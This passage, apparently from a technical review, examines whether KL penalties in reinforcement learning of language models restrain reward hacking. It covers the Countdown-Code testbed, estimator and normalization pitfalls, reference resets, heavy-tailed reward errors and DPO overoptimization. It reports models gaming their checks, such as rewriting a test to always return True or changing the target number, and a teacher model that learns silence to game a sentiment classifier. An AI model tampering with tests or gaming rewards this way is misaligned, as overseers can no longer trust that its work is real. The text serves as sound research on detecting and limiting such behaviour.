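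The simplest way to compare runs fairly is to choose a level of true reward and measure exploitation at the first checkpoint where each run reaches it. It has to be the first because true reward often rises and then falls, so a run can pass the same level twice with very different amounts of exploitation. If the run with the limit never reaches the chosen level, the experimenters should say so, because low exploitation may only reflect how little the model has learned, as it does in an untrained model.

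Deng and colleagues use another method. They measure the share of correct, exploit-free solutions just before the onset of exploitation, which shows how much a developer could gain by stopping training as soon as exploitation takes over. In their experiments, the curricula that delayed onset also raised this share by a relative 4.7%, so slower learning alone does not explain the delay.

The results can then be read as follows:

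| Runs with the limit, compared with runs without it | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Exploitation levels off lower, with equal or higher true reward | Bounding limit |
| Exploitation is lower at equal true reward, but later reaches the same level | Delaying limit |
| Exploitation comes later, but is the same at equal true reward | Delaying limit that works only by slowing training |
| Same onset step and same final level | Incidental limit |
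| Exploitation and true reward are both lower throughout | Unclear; the limit may have prevented learning in general |

### Countdown-Code as a testbed

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment that makes this kind of experiment possible with modest resources. It uses the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank space for an expression, and `test.py` contains the function that checks the answer. The model can edit either file and returns both.

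The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. A separate program checks this using the original numbers and target. In one problem, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. One model failed to find a solution and rewrote the checking function so that it always returned `True`. Another left the function alone and changed the target to 175, which it could reach. A detector that checked only for changes to the test file would have missed the second exploit.

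When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models, only two learned to exploit the environment. The other six improved at the game. If someone had tested a KL penalty on one of those six without a baseline run, the penalty would have appeared to prevent exploitation completely.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its own test, a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a problem, and 1.2% of the solutions they kept contained exploits. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never exploited, but most of the larger ones learned to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually exploited in 96.3% of its responses.

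Llama-3.1-8B never learned the exploit after the same fine-tuning. This seems specific to that model rather than common to the Llama family, since the smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% when the researchers fine-tuned it on data with more exploits.

That result comes from an ablation of the fine-tuning data, in which the same change affected models differently. The researchers fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. Llama-3.2-3B's exploitation rate ended near 80% in every case, so cleaner data only delayed exploitation. With 5% exploits, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while both reached roughly 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%. For these two models, cleaner data seems to have lowered the final rate, although a longer run might have closed the gap. A limit tested on only one model could be classified wrongly for the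 others.

When the researchers removed all the exploits from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, exploitation stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. This shows what the model can achieve at the game without cheating. A strict instruction not to touch the tests also suppressed exploitation, but the true reward fell to zero. The two measures would have looked about equally good if the researchers had checked only the exploitation rate.

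Measurements also have to use the same sampling settings. The 96.3% figure comes from always choosing the most probable token. When the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, which lets the model sometimes choose less probable tokens, the rate was 85.0%. That eleven-point difference could easily be mistaken for the effect of a limit.

Khalifa and colleagues did not vary any of the standard limits, and their published settings include no KL weight, clipping range or number of seeds. To test a KL penalty in their environment, an experimenter could start with the contaminated version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, confirm that it exploits the proxy when the KL weight β is zero, and then repeat the run with several larger values of β and about ten seeds each. A weight that bounds exploitation would keep the final exploitation rate far below 96% while the true reward approached 0.78. The experimenter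 would also need to choose the reference policy carefully. The same β could give different results depending on whether the policy is copied before or after the contaminated fine-tuning, because only the later copy has been exposed to the exploit.

The computing time is manageable but not trivial. Each experiment took up to 60 hours on two A40 graphics processors, so testing five KL weights with ten seeds each could occupy a machine with two A40s for about four months. The environment covers only open cheating within a single response, so a limit that passes this test might still fail against an agent that hides an exploit or spreads it over many steps.

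## Checking that a KL penalty is really applied

A KL penalty may fail to pull the policy toward the reference policy even when the configuration file sets β to 0.04. The training code must estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens, turn the estimate into a gradient, and weigh that gradient against the reward gradient. Any of these steps can go wrong without causing an error message. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports such errors in several open-source projects and in the pseudocode of well-known papers.

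### The K1 and K3 estimators

Training code usually relies on one of two estimates, K1 or K3. Both use only the probabilities of the token that the model actually produced:

$$\mathrm{K1}_t=-\ln r_t,\qquad \mathrm{K3}_t=r_t-1-\ln r_t,\qquad r_t=\frac{p^{\mathrm{ref}}_t}{p_t}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy, and $p^{\mathrm{ref}}_t$ is its probability under the reference policy. K1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence, and it can be negative for a single token. K3 adds the term $r_t-1$, which averages to zero, so that the estimate is never negative and is usually less noisy.

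In the earlier example, the policy chooses an exploit half the time, while the reference policy chose it 1% of the time. For the exploit, K1 is 3.91 and K3 is 2.93. For the honest attempt, K1 is −0.68 and K3 is 0.30. Both estimates average 1.61 nats, the true divergence, so either is fine for a training log as long as the tokens come from the current policy. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that GRPO's estimate becomes biased once the current policy has moved away from the sampling policy.

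### In the reward or in the loss

The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO implementations usually do, or add it to the loss (the quantity that the optimizer minimizes), as GRPO does. In the reward, the estimate acts as a fixed number that makes a sampled response more or less attractive. In the loss, the software differentiates the estimate itself. Each placement supplies only one part of the full gradient:

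$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\hat K]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla \hat K]}_{\text{in the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\hat K\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta]}_{\text{in the reward}}.$$

The second part exists because new weights change which responses the model produces, and automatic differentiation doesn't follow the gradient through the sampling.

With K1 in the loss, the part that remains is worthless. The reference policy is frozen, so differentiating K1 leaves only $\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$, and the average of that is

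$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\,\mathrm{K1}]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The reference policy has dropped out of the calculation, so nothing pulls the model toward it. Individual batches still give nonzero gradients, which push the weights in random directions, and a larger β makes these pushes larger. The log still shows a correct KL value. Tang and Munos tried to minimize the KL divergence this way in a toy problem with 100 possible responses, and the divergence increased.

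It also follows that K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, since the missing part is zero. K3 gives a wrong gradient in either place. In the loss, it pulls the policy toward the reference by reducing the KL divergence with the two policies exchanged. (Papers disagree about which order to call "reverse KL", so the name alone doesn't settle what a library computes.)

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four arrangements. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition maths problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The table compares the results with the pull in the two-response example, meaning how strongly the penalty lowers the log-odds of the exploit when β is 1.

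| Arrangement | Pull when the policy exploits 50% of the time | Pull at 99% | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | 1.15 | 0.09 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.49 | 0.98 | stable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.66 | −0.89 | partial or complete collapse at every β |

The negative number means that the penalty pushes the policy further from its reference. At 99% exploitation, the K3 estimate is about 93 for the rare honest attempt and 3.6 for the exploit, so subtracting it from the reward lowers the honest attempt's reward far more. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' suggestion that bias and variance in the gradient caused the collapse.

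With K1 in the loss, Llama trained stably only at a β of 0.1. Qwen was more robust but still failed at a β of 1. The paper's text and a figure caption differ on the values in between. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as training without a penalty, as expected from the zero gradient.

Putting K3 in the loss, as GRPO usually does, was stable but produced weaker models than putting K1 in the reward. At a β of 0.05, K1 in the reward improved Qwen's scores by a relative 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions. Raising β lowered scores with both methods. The researchers scored answers against known solutions, so these runs show whether a penalty works as intended but not whether it restrains exploitation.

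K3 in the loss also leads to a different end point. A run with the correct gradient that reaches its optimum ends at

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward. Suppose an exploit earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0, and the reference policy exploits 1% of the time. At a β of 0.5, the correct penalty holds exploitation at 7%. Under the formula that Tang and Munos give for K3 in the loss, it reaches 51%.

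In their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and a β of 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave almost the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence, probably because the policy stayed close to its reference. The results differed when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, and K3 in the loss made little progress. Exploitation can move a policy far from its reference, so similar results close to the reference are weak evidence that K3 in the loss would restrain it.

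### DeepSeek's correction

*DeepSeek-V3.2* repairs the estimate by multiplying K3 by the ratio ρ between the current and sampling policies. Because ρ contains the current policy, differentiating the product brings back the missing part of the gradient:

$$\nabla(\rho_t\,\mathrm{K3}_t)=-\rho_t\ln r_t\;\nabla\ln p_t.$$

When the sampling and current policies are identical, ρ equals 1 and each token gets the gradient that K1 in the reward would give for that token's own divergence. The correction also removes a source of extreme updates. Without it, the gradient has the weight $1-r_t$, which has no lower limit. If a token's probability has fallen from 10% in the reference policy to 0.0001% in the current policy, the size of the weight is about 100,000 without the correction and 11.5 with it when ρ is 1. DeepSeek says the uncorrected weights cause noisy updates that make training unstable.

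*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even with this correction, a KL term in the loss penalises each token only for its own divergence, not for its effect on later tokens. If a model opens with a plan to rewrite the tests, that opening makes a long run of unusual tokens more likely, but the KL term doesn't penalise the opening for them. The paper's remedy subtracts the K1 values of the current and all later tokens, weighted by β, from each token's advantage. It gave the best results on all six maths benchmarks for a 30-billion-parameter model and mixed results for two smaller ones.

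### What a given β costs in reward

The weight β sets the penalty for each nat of KL divergence. Even if the gradient is correct, the strength of this penalty relative to the reward depends on how the code scales the reward.

GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation but leaves a KL term in the loss undivided. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate $p$, the effective weight in units of the original reward is

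$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}=\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

The square root is never more than 0.5, so the penalty has at most half its nominal strength. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, warns that if developers stop dividing by the standard deviation and keep the old β, the penalty can instead dominate and suppress learning. The advantage formula in DeepSeek-V3.2 leaves out the division, so the same β would have more effect there than in DeepSeekMath.

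With a β of 0.04 and a group of eight responses in which one exploit is the only success, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the effective β is 0.013. With one success among 64 responses, it is 0.005. The penalty is therefore weakest when successes are rare, which is also when a successful exploit receives its largest advantage.

The same calculation works for an exploit's rise from 1% to 100% of responses. Yao and colleagues show that, with pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. If only the exploit succeeds, $p$ rises by 0.99 but GRPO's objective rises by 2.94. Fully adopting the exploit requires a KL divergence of 4.61 nats, which incurs a penalty of 0.18 at a β of 0.04. Relative to GRPO's gain, this penalty is as weak as one with a β of about 0.013 would be relative to the plain reward's gain.

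Averaging over tokens can change the penalty much more. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens diverges by 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats in total. The penalty is 10β if the code subtracts the total from the reward, but only 0.01β if it subtracts the average. GRPO's formula also averages over tokens, but it averages the advantage and the KL term together, so both gradients scale equally and their relative weight within each response is unchanged. Training logs can also report either the total or the average, so a logged KL of 0.01 might mean 10 nats per response.

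Putting the penalty in the reward causes a different problem if the code divides by the standard deviation. If all eight responses pass, their rewards differ only in the KL penalty, and the division enlarges these small differences into full-sized advantages. β cancels, so values of 0.04 and 0.0004 give the same result. Yao and colleagues found that GRPO with the penalty in the reward collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried. Shah and colleagues avoided this in their maths runs by using a baseline that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their recommendation to put K1 in the reward therefore isn't safe to follow in standard GRPO.

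### How reference resets weaken β

Some pipelines periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, which lets the policy move further at the same nominal β. If every round reaches its optimum, each one multiplies a response's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ before rescaling, so after $i$ rounds

$$\pi_i(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{iR(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/(\beta/i)}.$$

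Ackermann and colleagues derive the same result. A β of 0.1 with ten resets, counting the initial setting of the reference as one, acts like a β of 0.01. In the two-response example with a β of 1, the exploit's probability is 2.7% with a fixed reference and 99.6% after ten rounds with the reference reset each round.

In practice, rounds often stop before their optimum, so the policy may not get that far. The equality applies only to the ideal end point, so it doesn't conflict with the summarization experiments in which resets beat every fixed-reference run.

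At the extreme, the reference is the sampling policy itself. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this reference in its GRPO baseline, with a β of 0.04, because its controlled experiments train from scratch and have no separate reference model. When rewards were sparse, setting β to zero made the error rise during training, so the penalty clearly had an effect. But it kept the policy near the data in the current batch rather than near a starting model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) builds a family of methods on the same choice of reference. With this reference, β limits only the size of each update, as in the Kimi-style loss.

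### Stability in asynchronous training

Many developers who still use a KL penalty do so to stabilize training on stale responses. The evidence that it does this is mixed. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown problems with responses from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. With a β of 0.005, training stayed stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. It became unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty.

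In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the penalty in the reward, as advised, but their run still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty. They trained Qwen2-1.5B on school maths problems with a lag of up to 12 updates and a β of 0.001. The smaller β may explain why their result differed from that of Shah and colleagues. So may the hardware, which they chose because it enlarges numerical mismatches between the generating and training software. A longer lag can't explain the difference, since Shah and colleagues had tested longer ones.

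Huang and colleagues trace the collapse to the weights $w$ that correct for stale responses. When a few weights become very large, a few responses determine most of the update, and the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, falls. If one response in a batch of eight has a weight of 10 and the others have weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 1.1. The researchers lowered the learning rate whenever this number fell and used a baseline that reduces the variance of the gradient. Training then remained stable with a lag of 128 updates and no KL penalty.

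This kind of collapse differs from exploitation. In the collapsed runs that Huang and colleagues examined, training reward and accuracy on held-out problems fell together, whereas exploitation raises the reward without a matching rise in accuracy. A penalty that prevents collapse does not necessarily restrain exploitation, and could even give an exploit more time to spread by letting a run continue for longer.

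### A checklist for an unfamiliar pipeline

- Estimator: find the formula in the code, because an option called "kl" may mean K1, K3 or something else. Check whether the code corrects for stale samples.
- Placement: reject K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward. For K1 in the reward, Shah and colleagues list `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` with `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` in the verl library. In OpenRLHF, they set `kl_estimator="k1"` and leave `use_kl_loss` unset.
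- Normalization: note whether the code divides advantages by their standard deviation, whether it does so before or after subtracting the penalty, and whether it sums or averages the KL over tokens. Then convert β into reward per nat.
- Reset schedule: count how often the reference changes, and divide β by that number for a rough lower estimate of its strength.
- Measured KL over the run: log the total per response against the original starting model, since a value measured from the latest reference drops to zero at every reset. As a direct test, take a checkpoint that has already drifted, switch off the task reward and train on the penalty alone. The KL divergence should fall.

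## Calculating what a KL penalty can prevent

If a KL penalty works correctly, how much it can limit an exploit can be predicted from three numbers: how often the reference policy already exploits, how much extra proxy reward the exploit earns, and the penalty coefficient β. The prediction applies to a run that reaches its optimum, but real runs can end elsewhere. Each of the three numbers can also turn out worse than developers expect.

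### The ideal solution

For a single prompt, training with the penalty maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward and the probabilities $\pi(y)$ must sum to 1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ must equal the same constant λ for every response:

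$$R(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta=\lambda.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the end point already used to compare K1 and K3:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}.$$

Z only makes the probabilities sum to 1, and it disappears when we compare two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}.$$

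The same formula works for a group of responses as long as they all earn the same reward, so "the exploit" can stand for a thousand different ways to disable a test, with their probabilities added together. β has to be in units of reward per nat, after correcting for any scaling the code applies to rewards and advantages.

### When the exploit scores higher

Suppose the reference policy exploits once in 10,000 responses, and the proxy scores the exploit 1 reward unit higher than an honest answer. With a β of 0.5, the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its share rises to only about 0.07% of responses. With a β of 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the share reaches 69%. With a β of 0.02, the factor is $e^{50}$, and nearly all responses use the exploit.

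Exploitation goes from rare to almost complete over a narrow range of β. In this example, the exploit's share rises from 1% to 99% as β falls from 0.22 to 0.07. A developer who lowers β by a factor of three to speed up training could lose almost all of the protection.

Exploiting with certainty, when the exploit's original probability is 1 in 10,000, requires a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. At a β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.18 reward, while the exploit gains 1. At a β of 0.5, the penalty is 4.6, so full exploitation isn't worthwhile. But the penalty depends only on rarity, so a β that blocks this exploit also blocks an equally rare correct solution.

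Developers know β, but they have to estimate the other two numbers. They can estimate the exploit's reference probability by sampling from the reference policy and counting exploits, provided they know what the exploit looks like. If 1,000 samples contain no exploits, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). With a β of 0.2, the formula predicts 1.5% exploitation if the starting rate is 0.01%, but 31% if it is 0.3%.

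The reward gap matters even more, because doubling it has the same effect as halving β. A checker that gives 0 or 1 limits the gap to 1, but a learned reward model might have no limit. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the reward model that best fits the data scores it infinitely higher than the first, and no finite β can keep the policy away from it. In practice, training stops long before this, so the reward model's errors are finite, but the example shows how a rarely compared response can end up with an enormous reward. The paper addresses the problem in the reward model rather than the penalty, by gradually replacing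 the win-or-lose labels with the model's own softer predictions.

### When the exploit and an honest solution score the same

In RLVR, an exploit often earns the same reward as a correct solution. The exponent is then zero, whatever the value of β. Both become more common as failures become rarer, but the ratio of exploits to correct solutions stays the same as in the reference policy.

How much a KL penalty helps depends on the prompt. If the reference policy solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and exploits 0.01% of the time, there is one exploit for every 2,000 honest solutions. Even when the trained policy always passes, only 0.05% of its responses are exploits. But if the honest success rate is one in a million and the exploit rate is still 0.01%, exploits outnumber honest solutions by 100 to 1. With a small β, the trained policy then exploits 99% of the time. With a β of 0.1, it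 exploits 68% of the time and mostly fails otherwise.

A training set usually contains both kinds of prompt. If 5% of the prompts are as hard as the second one, the overall exploitation rate will be about 5%, nearly all of it on problems the model can't solve. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so an exploit it learns on hard problems may spread to easier ones.

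Without a penalty, nothing in the objective preserves the ratio of exploits to honest solutions, since every mixture earns the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training to maximize average reward tends to settle on a few of the equally rewarded outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this tendency and needs careful tuning. Whether the dominant outcome is honest can then depend on chance.

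*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) suggests that a KL penalty can preserve the reference policy's mix of solutions, but not reliably. With a β of 0.3, a small Qwen model scored 0.931 for diversity among its correct solutions on the PantryPlan task, close to the initial policy's 0.91. On another task, MathIR, it scored 0.099 with the same β. It solved 21% of the MathIR problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% when training replayed its earlier correct solutions instead of using a penalty.

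The protection also depends on the exploit and the honest solution earning the same reward, or rewards that differ by much less than β. Suppose a short exploit avoids a length penalty and earns 0.05 more than an honest solution. On the easy prompt above, the exploit's share rises from 0.05% to 0.6% with a β of 0.02, and to 92% with a β of 0.005.

### Why real runs can miss the ideal solution

The formula assumes that training continues until the objective stops improving, that the penalty's gradient is correct, and that the model can represent the ideal distribution. The errors described in the previous section make the gradient incorrect, and resetting the reference policy changes the distribution that training converges to.

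An exploit also has to appear in a sampled response before training can reinforce it. With 1,024 responses per step, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in each step, so it will probably appear within the first few dozen. An exploit with a probability of one in a billion may never appear, even though the formula predicts that it will take over at a β of 0.02. The formula can therefore overstate the risk from such rare exploits, unless training on similar responses makes them more common first.

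The calculation can be too optimistic about responses that score badly. In the ideal solution, a response that scores 1 below the rest becomes $e^{1/\beta}$ times less likely relative to them. But Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard training only lowers the probability of responses it samples. They trained a small model, DistilGPT2, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability of offensive completions. PPO and a simpler algorithm reduced that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. Adding a second model that searched for bad completions, so that training could suppress them, brought the probability much lower with almost no loss of average reward. Similarly, if developers close a loophole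 halfway through a run, the exploit may survive at a low rate even though it is no longer rewarded, because the policy seldom produces it.

A neural network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly. For pass-or-fail rewards, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a model can't reach this distribution, a small β favors whichever reachable policy passes most often, however far it is from the reference policy. The ratio between exploits and honest solutions may then change. If it is easier for a network to always disable the tests than to solve most problems and disable the tests on a few, the exploit could become dominant even on prompts where it would stay rare according to the formula.

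### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

These calculations assume a fixed reward for the exploit, but a reward model might give a few very rare responses enormous scores by mistake. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) asks whether a KL penalty still works then. It writes the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, and finds that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows.

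A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, $e^{sx}\Pr(X>x)\to\infty$ for every $s>0$. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Power laws, which describe many financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as close to zero as you like. To construct one, choose a high threshold $t$, raise the total probability of all responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, and leave everything else in proportion. The average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more, since a share $c/t$ of responses now scores at least $t$. The KL divergence is approximately

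$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}.$$

For example, if $c=10$ and the tail follows a power law, $\Pr(U>t)=t^{-3}$, then a policy with a threshold of 10,000 produces extreme responses 0.1% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million, the figures are 0.001% and 0.0003 nats. The proxy reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. With an exponential tail, $\Pr(U>t)=e^{-t}$, the same construction gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats however high the threshold is.

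Nearly all of this policy's responses are the same as before, so the true reward hardly changes. Kwa et al. call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With heavy tails, the formula for the ideal solution also fails because Z is infinite for every β, so raising β does not help.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward under the ideal solution grows without limit as β approaches zero. In this case, the developer gets a better model by loosening the penalty.

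To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences did too, but Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also used an optimization method to search for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, for a gain of less than 0.03 reward. Even at a β of 0.02, the penalty would be about ten times the gain.

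The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist but not that training finds them. In the example with a threshold of 10,000, the extreme responses start with a probability of one in a trillion, and PPO would almost certainly never sample one unless it approached them through less extreme responses. Developers can rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward. Checkers that give 0 or 1 do this, so catastrophic Goodhart isn't a concern for most RLVR. But limiting the reward can distort the task if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a loss from growing past the cap.

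The light-tailed result offers limited reassurance because real errors are probably not independent of the true reward. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under continued optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that responses with large errors also tend to be worse. For example, an answer that flatters the user may be both overrated and less accurate.

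### Reference policies that only imitate

The calculator is useful only if bad behavior is rare under the reference policy. Developers tend to assume it is, because the reference policy learned from text written by people who rarely behave that way. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption can fail. Even a model that predicts people well is uncertain about what they would do, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take.

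Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance. A policy identical to the imitator then has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from people. A KL penalty can prevent such actions only if the imitator gives them almost no probability. Training the imitator doesn't ensure this, because it only ensures reasonable probability for what people do.

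The paper's main theorem makes this precise for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts whatever maximizes the reward. Both fit the past data equally well, so the imitator has to keep some belief in the second. If describing the event and the switch takes Δ extra bits of program, that belief is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as strong as the belief in the original hypothesis.

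A policy can therefore wait for the new event and then pursue the reward, with a total KL divergence of at most about 0.69Δ nats. If the switch took 20 bits to describe, the bound would be 14 nats, which is a penalty of 0.28 reward at a β of 0.02. The bound doesn't depend on how well the people behaved or on how long the policy acts after the event. More data hardly helps, because it rules out only switches at events that have already happened, and the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extraordinarily slowly.

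The researchers tested part of this argument on Mixtral 8x7B, a pretrained model without chat training. One copy played a student and another a teacher, and they used PPO to train the teacher to get replies with positive sentiment from the student. They first tried an ordinary penalty with a fixed β, but couldn't find a value that worked. The penalty became negligible at a low β once the teacher found a strategy that scored well, while a high β kept the teacher from starting to learn. They therefore gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

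With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model also assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher followed the same strategy less consistently. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

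A KL budget of $B$ nats lets a policy fully adopt any behavior with a reference probability of at least $e^{-B}$. For 10 nats that is about 1 in 22,000, and for 20 nats about 1 in 500 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was within 10 nats of the reference model but further than that from the people the reference model imitated. The total KL mattered more than the average per token. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was as common as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20.

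The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. It also doesn't test the claim that strategies for maximizing reward are simple in general, since silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run. Most pipelines use a reference policy that has been through supervised fine-tuning, which probably makes repeated silence much rarer than it is in a raw pretrained model. But supervised fine-tuning is imitation too, so it lowers the probability of particular bad behaviors without removing the uncertainty about new situations.

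Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to some other measures of distance. If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, any policy with a finite KL divergence from it does too. They propose keeping the penalty but replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. With high probability, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the people it imitates. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks for help. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for language models.

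### The implicit penalty in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no reward model and no sampling. It comes from the same ideal solution, rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$R(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z.$$

The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt doesn't contain Z. DPO puts this difference into the standard model of human choices, in which people prefer one answer to another with a probability of $\sigma(\text{reward difference})$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

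$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

The β in this loss is an implicit KL weight. The code never calculates a KL divergence, and the loss only involves answers that are in the dataset. If people compared $y_w$ and $y_l$ many times and chose $y_w$ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, the loss is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by 1/β, as in the ideal solution. But most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair. The loss then keeps falling as the difference between the log-ratios grows, whatever the value of β, just as a single comparison produced an infinite reward in the three-response example.

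DPO models do overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three loss functions, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against those in the dataset. Weaker implicit penalties let the models move further from the reference policy, and as they did so their win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' curve for PPO fitted the results well. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so limiting training to one pass would not have prevented the decline.

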